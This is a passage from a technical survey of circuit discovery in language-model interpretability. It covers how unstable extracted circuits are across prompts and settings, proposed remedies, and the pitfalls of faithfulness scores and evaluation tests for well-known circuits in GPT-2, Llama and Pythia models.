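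The standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was typically about half the mean effect. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Some of this variation comes from the model, since an edge may matter more in one sentence than in another, but EAP's approximation adds to it.

An average can be reliable even when scores vary widely between prompts. If the standard deviation of an edge's scores equals their mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of that mean, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. That is precise enough to tell an important edge from a negligible one, but not to rank two edges whose scores are close.

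### How a cut-off magnifies noise

Suppose two edges have true mean scores of 1.00 and 0.95, and their scores vary independently across prompts, each with a standard deviation equal to its mean. On a single prompt, the gap between the scores has a standard deviation of √(1.00² + 0.95²), or 1.38. Averaging over 100 prompts reduces this to 0.138, which is still almost three times the true gap of 0.05. If the averages follow a normal distribution, the weaker edge will have the higher average about 36% of the time.

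| Variation between prompts | Wrong order with 100 prompts | Wrong order with 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the mean, as is common with EAP | 36% | 13% |
| Half the mean, as with exact effects | 23% | 1% |

If the cut-off falls between the two edges, every wrong ranking changes the circuit, although the model has not changed. Reducing the error rate to 5% would take about 2,060 prompts in the noisier case. Wrong rankings are less common if the two edges' scores tend to rise and fall together across prompts. With a correlation of 0.9, 100 prompts would give the wrong order only 13% of the time.

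A real network can have many edges close to the cut-off, so many such errors can occur at once. Méloux and colleagues studied EAP and its variants, but they argue that any method that averages scores from a limited set of prompts and then selects edges will have some version of this problem.

### What happened when researchers repeated the extraction

Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to measure how much circuits change. They made 100 datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original, allowing repeats, and ran EAP-IG from start to finish on each. The average overlap between pairs of the resulting circuits was 0.561.

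| Model | Greater-than | Indirect object | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Not reported | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

The perfect score for GPT-2 small is less impressive than it looks, because nearly every setting the researchers tried on that task returned a circuit with just one edge. Without that score, the average falls to 0.50.

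Some of the low scores also need careful interpretation. The indirect object circuits in the two Llama models gave a different answer from the full model on about two-thirds of prompts. These were poor circuits, so their instability is weak evidence of how much a good circuit would vary. The greater-than results are more worrying, because those circuits matched the full model on 79% of prompts, yet any two typically shared only about half to three-fifths of their edges.

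The average overlap between circuits was 0.79 with newly generated datasets and 0.80 with reworded prompts, both higher than with the bootstrap. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the underlying mechanism may be more robust than the individual edges. But new datasets also contain sampling noise, so one would not expect them to give steadier results than the bootstrap. The circuits also differed in quality. For indirect objects in Llama-3.2-1B, the error rate was 66% with the bootstrap and 15% with new datasets. Something other than the choice of prompts must have differed between the experiments.

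Changing the method's settings could have a larger effect than changing the prompts. On the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one version of EAP-IG summed the scores and replaced activations with averages, and it found 28 edges. Another version took the median score and replaced activations with corrupted ones, and it found ten. The two circuits shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086, yet their error rates were almost the same, at 19% and 20%. On the indirect-object task in the base Llama model, the circuits ranged from five to 448 edges, depending on the settings.

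The strength of the intervention also affected the results. Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts to GPT-2 small with random noise at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5, and the overlap between circuits varied most at around 0.2. They point out that changing the strength changes the question being tested, because the components that respond to a small disturbance may not be the ones that respond to a large one.

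The researchers also varied the prompts and several settings together on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. Across 330 circuits, the method selected only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges at least once, so the choices were far from random. But only a handful of edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, and none appeared in all of them.

Larger models seem to give less stable circuits. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly, the circuits it found overlapped far less in their largest model than in their smallest. But because of memory limits, ACDC used only 64 prompts per circuit in the largest model, compared with 256 in the smallest, which could explain some of the drop in overlap.

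One would expect unstable circuits under non-identifiability, where several explanations fit equally well however much data researchers collect. But the instability does not prove non-identifiability, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge, because more prompts or more accurate scores might remove much of the variation.

### Better scores

Wu and colleagues argue that integrated gradients cause some of the instability and that conductance reduces it. Their main theoretical result concerns functions that add up the outputs of separate branches, as the residual stream does. A good scoring method should give a larger score to the branch whose corruption changes the total more. They prove that, for these functions, conductance always does this and integrated gradients can fail to.

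Adding a second activation, b, to the earlier example produces such a failure. Let b rise steadily from 0 to 1.5 and add directly to the metric, so that M = max(a − 1, 0) + b. Patching gives an effect of 2 for a and 1.5 for b, and conductance gives the same values. EAP-IG gives 1.27 for a and 1.5 for b, so it wrongly ranks b above a. Conductance is exact here because summing gradient times change in activation along a branch gives the total change in that branch's contribution.

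The guarantee does not hold when branches interact. Suppose M = min(a + b, 1), and a and b each rise from 0 to 1. Either one is enough to produce the full output, so corrupting only one has no effect, but conductance gives each a score of 0.5. The conductance scores may be more useful because they reveal both members of a redundant pair, but they no longer match the patching results. Wu and colleagues argue that additive functions are still informative because any smooth function is approximately additive over small changes.

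In the example, EAP-IG would return the same wrong scores every time, so a more correct ordering need not be a more stable one. Wu and colleagues tested whether conductance makes circuits more repeatable, using two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. For each of three tasks, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. They treated each template separately because different templates can activate different circuits.

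Circuits found with conductance overlapped about as much as those found with EAP-IG, or more, and were about equally faithful. This is modest but useful evidence, since four sets give only six pairs to compare. But the exact effects that Méloux and colleagues measured still varied by half their mean, so even a perfect scoring method would sometimes misrank edges with similar effects when it had few prompts.

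### Keeping the edges that recur

Another remedy is to run the selection many times and keep the edges that survive. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, applied this idea to the choice of cut-off. The method starts from an attribution graph, which shows how learned features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. It prunes the same graph with several pairs of thresholds, one for features and one for edges, and sorts the edges by how often they survive:

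- Core edges survive every time.
- Contingent edges survive at least half the time, but not always.
- Edges that survive less than half the time count as noise.

If each setting is stricter than the last in every respect, the core is the same as the result of the strictest setting. Parekh therefore combined strict feature thresholds with loose edge thresholds, and vice versa.

Parekh tested the method on 50 short factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B and 20 in Llama-3.2-1B. The pruned graphs from nine settings overlapped by only about 0.33 to 0.35 on average, even though the model, prompt and scores were the same. The core circuits were about 40 times smaller than the union of the pruned graphs.

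Parekh then copied the activations of the core features from one prompt to another with a different answer. This moved the output 57% as far towards the first prompt's answer as copying every feature in the union did. Copying the same number of random features moved it 20% as far. The result supports the features in the core, but the experiment did not test the individual edges between them.

Parekh states that CIRCUS offers no formal guarantee. An edge's survival rate applies only to the chosen settings, and adding a harsher setting can shrink the core. The method also analyses one prompt at a time, so it doesn't measure how the circuit changes across prompts.

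### What a certified circuit guarantees

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses changes to the prompts with a mathematical guarantee. Its method can be added to any localisation method that takes a set of prompts. It deletes each prompt with probability p, finds a circuit from those that remain, and repeats this 1,000 times. It certifies an edge as part of the circuit if the edge appears in more than a share τ of the runs, such as 90%, and as outside the circuit if the edge is absent from more than that share. (This τ is unrelated to ACDC's threshold.) The method abstains on all other edges and leaves them out of the circuit.

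The guarantee rests on a simple argument. Suppose that someone adds, removes or replaces r prompts. Any run that deletes all of the affected prompts will give the same circuit as before, and the probability of this is pʳ. The edits can therefore change an edge's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ. An edge that started above τ will keep its majority as long as

τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 0.5, or equivalently pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ.

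With τ = 0.9 and p = 0.95, this allows up to nine edits. The voting shares are estimated from a limited number of runs, so the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty.

*Certified Circuits* states as a theorem that the certified decision will not change, but its proof establishes only that the majority vote stays fixed. With the settings above, nine edits could reduce an edge's share from 91% to 54%. The edge would keep its majority, but the method would now abstain on it, so the certified circuit would change.

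The largest guarantees also depend on using very little data in each run. For one version of the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues report protection against 59 edits to a set of 100 prompts, which they achieved by deleting each prompt with 99% probability in each run. Runs then keep one prompt on average, and about 37% would keep none. Edits rarely change the vote because most runs don't include the edited prompts.

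The certificate covers small changes to the set of prompts, with the model, the localisation method and its settings held fixed. It does not cover an entirely new set of prompts, another kind of corruption or a different cut-off. It also does not show that the circuit is correct, since a method that ignored the prompts and always returned the same edges would receive a perfect certificate.

On three tasks in GPT-2 small, the certified circuits matched the accuracy of EAP-IG circuits with 38–75% fewer edges, although Anani and colleagues chose the best settings for each task. Certified circuits can still be large. The one for indirect objects kept 12.9% of the network's edges, or about 4,200.

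### How much stability is enough

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.8 share about 89% of their edges. In the paper's own bootstrap experiment, only one of the eight combinations of model and task reached that minimum, and its circuit has a single edge.

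A single overlap threshold of 0.8 has two weaknesses. First, overlap depends on circuit size. Two random selections of 90% of a network's edges would overlap by about 0.82 and pass, while changing one edge in a seven-edge circuit reduces the overlap to 0.75, which fails. Second, replacing a trivial edge lowers the overlap as much as replacing the most important one. A score of 0.8 is more informative when researchers also report the circuit's size, its faithfulness and how often each edge appears.

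Méloux and colleagues accept that circuits may have a stable core even though some edges change. Bayat Makou and colleagues found evidence of such a core. They used prompts with words of different frequencies to extract circuits for sequence copying. In the four larger of the five models, the edges shared by most of these circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave a similar result in all five models. In these cases, the unstable edges contributed very little to accuracy.

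A core can also leave out edges that the model needs. If two edges are interchangeable and each appears in half of the runs, a rule that keeps only the most frequent edges will discard both, and the circuit may stop working. Researchers therefore need to test whether the core is sufficient by itself.

Whether the unstable edges matter depends on the claim. To show that a small set of edges is enough to perform a task, a researcher needs only a core that works. Unstable edges are a serious problem for a claim that the model does not use a particular connection, because the connection may be missing from the circuit by chance. They also matter when researchers compare circuits, for example before and after further training. If the two circuits overlap by 0.5, but repeated extractions from the same model also overlap by 0.5, the comparison is no evidence that training changed the circuit.

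## How faithfulness is measured and what the scores hide

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how well it reproduces the model's behaviour, because two circuits can share few edges and still do this equally well. Similarity to a known circuit is a poor substitute. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes an EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-built indirect object circuit, yet had a faithfulness of 0%. A comparable circuit for the greater-than task scored 51%. But faithfulness scores are also imperfect, because they depend on how researchers run the test and calculate the result.

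### The normalised score

The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for the indirect object circuit is a simple ratio, the circuit's average logit difference (3.10) divided by the full model's (3.56). Many later studies subtract a baseline first:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit).

Each term is a value of the same metric, such as the logit difference. The empty circuit, which is the model with every component ablated, scores 0, and the full model scores 1. If researchers ablate by inserting activations from the corrupted prompt, the empty circuit behaves exactly like the full model on that prompt.

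The baseline can change the score a lot. Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the full model, −3 in the empty circuit and 0 in the circuit. The simple ratio is 0, but the normalised score is 3/6, or 0.5, even though the circuit gives the two names equal logits.

Neither version of the score has to fall between 0 and 1. A score above 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which can happen when it leaves out components that oppose that answer, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. A normalised score below 0 means that the circuit does worse than an empty circuit. Rai and colleagues report a score of −0.85 for an EAP circuit in GPT-2 on sentences with three people, even though they had found the circuit on sentences of that kind.

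A faithfulness score of 1.3 is as far from the full model's behaviour as a score of 0.7. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) calls a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. This rule has no upper limit, but the paper reports values above 100% as overshoot instead of rounding them down to 100%.

The score also depends on how many edges the researcher keeps. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for localisation methods, therefore measures faithfulness at several circuit sizes and summarises the resulting curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. A method that scored 0.5 at half of the sizes and 1.5 at the other half would have a CPR of 1.0, the same as a perfect match at every size, but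 a CMD of 0.5 instead of 0.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding what makes a model perform well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on a task. However, *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that CMD can penalise a method for correctly identifying strong opposing components, because including them in the circuit lowers faithfulness and raises CMD.

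### Logit difference, KL divergence and accuracy

The choice of metric can also decide whether a circuit looks faithful. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only three words and produces these logits:

| | "Mary" | "John" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| Circuit | 9 | 6 | 11 |

The logit difference between the names is 3 in both the full model and the circuit, so the circuit is perfectly faithful by that metric. But the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 95%, while the circuit gives it 12% and ranks "the" higher. The KL divergence, which compares all the probabilities, is about 2.0, where 0 would be a perfect match. Accuracy depends on which answers are allowed, because the circuit is right if it only has to choose between the two names but wrong if it can choose any word.

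KL divergence detects changes that the logit difference misses, but it also counts changes unrelated to the task. It has no upper limit, so it is hard to say whether a value of 0.3 is good. Wu and colleagues found infinite values in the 160-million-parameter Pythia, where the computer rounded some tiny probabilities to exactly zero.

Accuracy is easier to interpret, but it doesn't measure how strongly the circuit favours its answer. A circuit counts as correct whether it barely favours "Mary" or favours it far more than the full model does.

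Papers also use the word "faithfulness" for different measures. Bayat Makou and colleagues use it to mean KL divergence, where 0 is best, and call the circuit's accuracy "sufficiency".

### How test settings change the score

The concern that these scores reflect the test as well as the circuit goes back largely to Miller and colleagues. They identified six choices that define an ablation test:

| Choice | Options |
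|---|---|
| Level of detail | Layers, attention heads and MLP blocks, neurons or learned features |
| What to intervene on | Whole components, edges, or complete paths from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, an average, a value from another prompt, or noise |
| Token positions | Every position, or only certain ones |
| Direction | Corrupt a clean run, or restore a corrupted one |
| Target | The circuit, or everything outside it |

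Miller and colleagues re-examined three published circuits. For the indirect object circuit, the original test had replaced the outputs of whole heads with averages and distinguished between token positions. Changing one part of the procedure at a time moved the score in different directions:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
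| Use values from other prompts instead of averages | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Lower |
| Calculate the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages for each prompt instead of dividing one overall average by the other | Much higher |

Some combinations gave scores below 0%. The score was higher when the indirect object was the second of the two names than when it was the first. Miller and colleagues were most concerned about the result above 100%, because ablating edges at specific positions most closely matches what Wang and colleagues had claimed about the circuit.

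The second circuit, in a four-layer model without MLP blocks, completes a docstring (the description inside a Python function) with the name of the next parameter. The original researchers had specified edges and token positions but tested whole heads at all positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, the circuit did much better if they replaced the edges' values with averages than with values from other prompts. Restricting the circuit to its specified positions lowered the score, which suggests that important computation also happens at other positions.

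The third circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Its accuracy was far lower when the replacement values came from an athlete in a different sport than when they were averages. With averages, the fully ablated model scored about 33%, the same as guessing. With values from the other athlete, both the fully ablated model and the circuit scored 0%, because those values favoured the wrong sport. This does not refute the original study, which tried to find where the model recalls the fact rather than to describe a complete circuit.

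Miller and colleagues argue that no combination of settings gives the true score. They support this with tiny transformers that are compiled from a known program instead of trained. In one of them, an edge carries information that the program uses only to tell token positions apart. Zeroing the edge breaks the program, but replacing its value with one from another prompt has no effect, because the positions are the same in both prompts. So the edge belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

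An earlier evaluation tested ACDC and two other resampling-based methods against the zero-ablation circuit, and none of them recovered it fully. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the correct answer and ran all three methods on edges, each recovered it perfectly. Part of the methods' apparent error was therefore a mismatch between two definitions of the task.

### Extreme scores on single prompts

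Miller and colleagues also found that the indirect object circuit's score varied greatly between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to about 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

Wu and colleagues argued in 2026 that this variation is mostly harmless, and that the most extreme scores come from dividing by a number close to zero. Suppose the logit difference in the empty circuit is 0 on two prompts:

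| | Full model | Circuit | Gap | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak preference | 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.0 | 21 |
| Strong preference | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.25 |

The circuit differs from the model by the same amount both times, but one score looks disastrous and the other looks acceptable.

To test this explanation, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt, so that averaging edges over unlike prompts could not cause a poor score. On one subject-verb agreement template in GPT-2 small, most circuits scored close to 1, but one was off by about 20. Prompts on which the full model showed only a small effect tended to have the worst scores, although their absolute gaps tended to be smaller than those of other prompts.

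The pattern generally held across three tasks in GPT-2 small and the 160-million-parameter Pythia, though many of the individual correlations were not statistically significant. On the greater-than task, the absolute gap first grew with the size of the effect and then shrank, so Wu and colleagues excluded the prompts with the largest effects from that check.

The small denominator is only part of the explanation, because a circuit that always left out the same proportion of the effect would have the same score on every prompt. Wu and colleagues found that when a prompt produces a weaker effect, the most important edges lose a much larger share of their contribution than the minor ones. For example, the edges in a circuit might contribute 3.6 on a strong prompt and 0.3 on a weak one, while the excluded edges contribute 0.4 and 0.3. The circuit's score would drop from 0.9 to 0.5, even though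 the amount it leaves out also falls.

Scores for single prompts can also get worse as a circuit grows. For the most extreme prompt, a circuit of 31 edges scored within 0.27 of the ideal, but some larger circuits were off by about 80. Wu and colleagues suggest that the small circuit happened to match the model on that prompt without computing the answer in the same way. They therefore also report a pessimistic score for each circuit size, the worst result at that size or any larger one.

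These findings affect how faithfulness should be averaged over prompts. In the table's example, the mean of the two scores is (21 + 1.25)/2, or 11.1. Dividing the circuit's total effect by the model's total effect gives 6.05/4.05, or 1.49. Wu and colleagues prefer the second calculation because it gives less weight to prompts on which the model barely favours one answer over another. It also matches how localisation methods choose edges, which is usually by averaging each edge's score over all prompts.

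Dividing the circuit's total logit difference by the full model's can hide errors on individual prompts. If the full model's logit difference is 3 on each of two prompts and the circuit's is 6 on one and 0 on the other, the overall score is a perfect 1. The average absolute gap is 3, so reporting it as well would reveal the errors.

### Failures that normalisation does not explain

Wu and colleagues' argument does not cover cases where a circuit gives the wrong answer but the full model favours the right one by a clear margin. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such cases in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* using KL divergence, which is not divided by the size of the full model's effect. They tested each of the indirect object, docstring and greater-than circuits on a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts and examined the worst results.

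The main experiment paired every clean prompt with every corrupted one, so a sentence about a necklace and a restaurant could receive activations from one about a drink and a garden. A milder version used the original pairing rules, under which the place and the object had to match. The table gives the KL divergence between the model and the circuit.

| Circuit | Mixed pairs, mean | Mixed pairs, worst | Matched pairs, mean | Matched pairs, 99th percentile | Matched pairs, worst |
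|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The results for mixed pairs are hard to interpret because the corrupted prompts can add information as well as remove it. Seven of the ten worst docstring cases used the same corrupted prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit often answered "file" even though the clean prompt did not contain the word. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the harsher test by arguing that the published explanation of the indirect object circuit does not involve the place or the object, so changing them should not matter.

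The matched pairs give clearer evidence against the indirect object circuit. In one sentence, Alicia and Steven are at a hospital, and Steven gives someone a kiss. The full model favours "Alicia" over "Steven" by at least 3.1 logits, which is close to its usual margin on this task. The circuit favours "Steven" by at least 5.4 logits. In all ten of the worst examples the paper lists, the full model predicts the right name, while the circuit repeats the subject's name. In seven of them, the subject's name does not appear in the corrupted prompt, so the inserted activations could not have supplied it.

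Such failures are rare. The Alicia example has a KL divergence of 6.62, while 99% of matched pairs were below 2.49. These failures would not matter much to someone who only wants to know which heads usually contribute most to the model's behaviour. But they contradict the claim that the circuit accounts for that behaviour on every sentence of this type.

The failures may also follow a pattern, since the circuit did especially badly on sentences about a kiss or a necklace. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, but they did not test this explanation, and their dataset contained only eight objects. The greater-than circuit had no comparable failures. Even in the ten cases where it matched the full model least closely, its top answers were years that the task allows.

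Sampling can miss the worst prompts, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated how many prompts a researcher needs to put an upper limit on a high percentile instead. With 1,049 independent samples, for example, the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile with 95% confidence. This is a modest number for tasks with templates, but the limit doesn't cover the remaining 1% of prompts or prompts from outside the template.

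### Keeping edges or keeping whole components

Suppose a circuit includes one edge from an attention head that sends its output to 50 later components. An edge-level evaluation keeps the head's clean output on that edge and corrupts it on the other 49. A source-level evaluation keeps the clean output on all 50, because the head is the source of at least one selected edge. The circuit's score then includes the effect of 49 edges that the localisation method did not select.

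Bayat Makou and colleagues studied sequence copying in five Pythia models, using sets of prompts that differed in how common their words were. They took the core of edges that appeared in the circuits for every set and measured its accuracy with only those edges and with all the outgoing edges of its components (source-level evaluation). Source-level evaluation raised the core's accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest, from about 12% to about 97%.

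The 85-point gain was measured on a deliberately incomplete core and does not apply to complete circuits. The full ACDC circuits in the same model already had an average edge-level accuracy of 88%, so source-level evaluation could have added at most 12 points. The experiment shows that a source-level test can fail to detect that most of the necessary edges are missing. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not repeat this comparison on their second task, subject-verb agreement.

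Source-level scores are sometimes lower than edge-level ones. The indirect object circuit's score rose when Miller and colleagues switched from whole heads to edges. This may be because they measured logit difference instead of accuracy, and extra connections can carry signals against the right answer as well as for it. The edge-level result still did not confirm the circuit, because a median score well over 100% is also a poor match to the full model.

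The comparison weakens the evidence from published scores where researchers made a claim about particular edges but tested whole components. Examples are the 87% score for the indirect object circuit and the original docstring score. Both are evidence that a certain set of heads is enough to do most of the task, but not that the heads communicate only through the listed connections.

The same problem affects studies that compare circuits across tasks or models. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, all the comparisons they reviewed worked at the level of whole components. One of these, a 2024 study by Merullo and colleagues, found that the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 medium shared about 78% of their heads. Two tasks can use the same heads but connect them differently, so this result does not establish that the tasks share a circuit at the level of edges.

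The problem does not apply to the original evaluations of ACDC and the greater-than circuit, which ablated edges or paths. Testing whole components is also reasonable when the claim is only about components, but the reported circuit size should then include everything the test left intact. MIB does this by counting a selected component as if the circuit contained all its outgoing edges.

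## Tests that a faithful circuit can still fail

A circuit with a high faithfulness score can still contain useless edges, miss part of the mechanism, or consist mostly of components that the model needs for every task. Researchers have designed separate tests for these problems, and well-known circuits have failed many of them.

### Three statistical tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three common expectations about circuits into statistical tests.

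- **Equivalence.** The circuit should outscore the full model on about half of the prompts and fall short on the rest. The researchers allowed any share between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is ablated, the rest of the network should have no information about the task. Its score on a prompt should then be statistically unrelated to the full model's score on that prompt.
- **Minimality.** Every edge should matter. The researchers added random paths to the circuit and measured how much the score changed when they removed an edge from one of these paths. Removing a genuine circuit edge should change the score more than at least 90% of these removals do.

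They tested two circuits that a compiler had built into transformers and four that researchers had found in trained ones. One of the four, an induction circuit in a small model, continues repeated patterns. For example, after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", it predicts "ley".

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
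| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The minimality failures were large. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit and about 20% of the edges in the indirect object circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

The equivalence test is harder to interpret because it counts how often the circuit scores higher than the full model, but not by how much. A circuit whose logit difference was always 0.01 below the model's would fail, while one that was 3 above on half of the prompts and 3 below on the others would pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data revealed no violation, and the researchers did not measure how often these tests miss real violations.

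All four circuits did much better in comparisons with random circuits. The indirect object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so they are clearly not arbitrary selections. But the damage from ablating a circuit was a poor guide to its quality. When the researchers ablated by inserting activations from corrupted prompts, ablating either of these two circuits did more damage than ablating the entire model.

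### Circuits that serve every task

Removing a circuit may also ruin performance on a task only because the model needs those components for all tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) therefore asked whether the same circuit appears across a task's prompts and whether it is specific to that task.

They studied five models with two to four billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about colours, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the top-scoring 10% of components as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit was the set of components found in at least half of the prompt circuits.

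Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. The researchers measured specificity by setting a circuit's activations to zero and recording the drop in accuracy. The specificity gap is the drop from zeroing the task's own circuit minus the average drop from zeroing each of the other five tasks' circuits. They scored components with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves the total attribution from one layer to the next.

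| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were stable but hardly specific. For example, with EAP-IG, removing the addition circuit typically hurt a model's science answers about as much as removing the science circuit did. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few of their neurons recurred across prompts. Learned features, which the researchers tested only in Gemma-2-2B, behaved much like neurons.

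The circuits depended more on the method than on the task. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56, calculated on components instead of edges. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23.

MLP blocks explain much of this. In Gemma-2-2B, the EAP-IG circuits contained about 23 components, or 10% of the total, and more than 90% of these were MLP blocks. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so the circuits for any two tasks must share most of their components, and removing either circuit disables most of the model's MLP computation. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of these heads attended mostly to the start-of-text token, whatever the task.

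Li and Subramani also removed only the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. For addition, this eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, removing these supposedly distinctive components reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

The low specificity held when the researchers replaced activations with averages instead of zeros. However, they removed whole components, so the result does not rule out task-specific circuits at the level of edges. It does weaken the common inference that tasks which share components also share an algorithm. For instance, Merullo and colleagues' finding that tasks share heads would be more informative with a comparison to unrelated tasks.

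### Reproducing the model's mistakes

A circuit that explains a model's behaviour should also account for the model's wrong answers. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a circuit gives the same answer as the model, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong.

GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 indirect object prompts. The researchers evaluated circuits on all 884 of these prompts and on 10,000 that the model answered correctly, replacing everything outside the circuit with averages. Edge Pruning, one of the methods in the table, uses optimisation to learn which edges to keep.

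| Circuit | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built, 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% |

Only two answers are possible, so a coin toss would reproduce half of the model's errors. The hand-built circuit reproduced 15% of them because it usually gave the right name when the model did not. This failure barely affects the overall average because errors make up only 0.9% of prompts. The hand-built circuit agrees with the model on 98.8% of prompts, and reproducing every error would raise that only to 99.5%.

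The rarity of errors does not fully explain why circuits reproduce them less well than correct answers. On the hard half of ARC, Gemma-2-2B gave wrong answers to 38% of the prompts used to find the circuit. A circuit with 1% of the model's edges still matched 80.3% of the model's correct answers but only 54.4% of its errors.

Errors may also be fragile, because a model often makes them when two answers have nearly equal logits and a small disturbance can reverse the choice. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that the model had preferred by similar margins. In Llama-3.1-8B on the same task, with 2% of the edges, this restriction lowered agreement on correct answers from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% for errors, so fragility could explain the original gap there. But for indirect objects, a gap remained in every configuration they tested.

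The results also depend on the ablation method. When the researchers used activations from other prompts instead of averages, the hand-built circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but its agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2%. A circuit need not match correct answers more often than errors. On the docstring task, one EAP-IG circuit matched 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers.

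The researchers then searched for the missing parts of the hand-built circuit. They restored attention heads at particular token positions, choosing additions that reproduced more errors without losing many correct answers. With 63 additions, the final version reproduced 75.1% of the model's 225 errors on 26,000 fresh prompts, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced 41.3% of the errors at best. Shifting the circuit's output towards the subject's name, far enough to lose the same number of correct answers, reproduced only 20.4%.

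The word for the object influenced many of these mistakes. The added heads passed information about the object to the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name movers away from the subject. When the researchers replaced only this information with its value for the word "snack", the circuit switched to the correct name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso had suspected a similar influence when the circuit failed on sentences about kisses and necklaces.

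The hand-built circuit would be little help in explaining why GPT-2 small failed on a particular sentence, because the circuit usually gets those sentences right. Someone who only wants to know how the model succeeds at the task could reasonably ignore its errors.

### Models with a known circuit

All of these tests check for signs of a wrong or incomplete circuit when the correct circuit is unknown. Another approach is to build a transformer with a known circuit and see whether a localisation method can find it.

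*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a working transformer. A researcher writes the program, for example to reverse a sequence, in a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. Researchers fully understand the resulting model, but its weights look unlike those that training produces.

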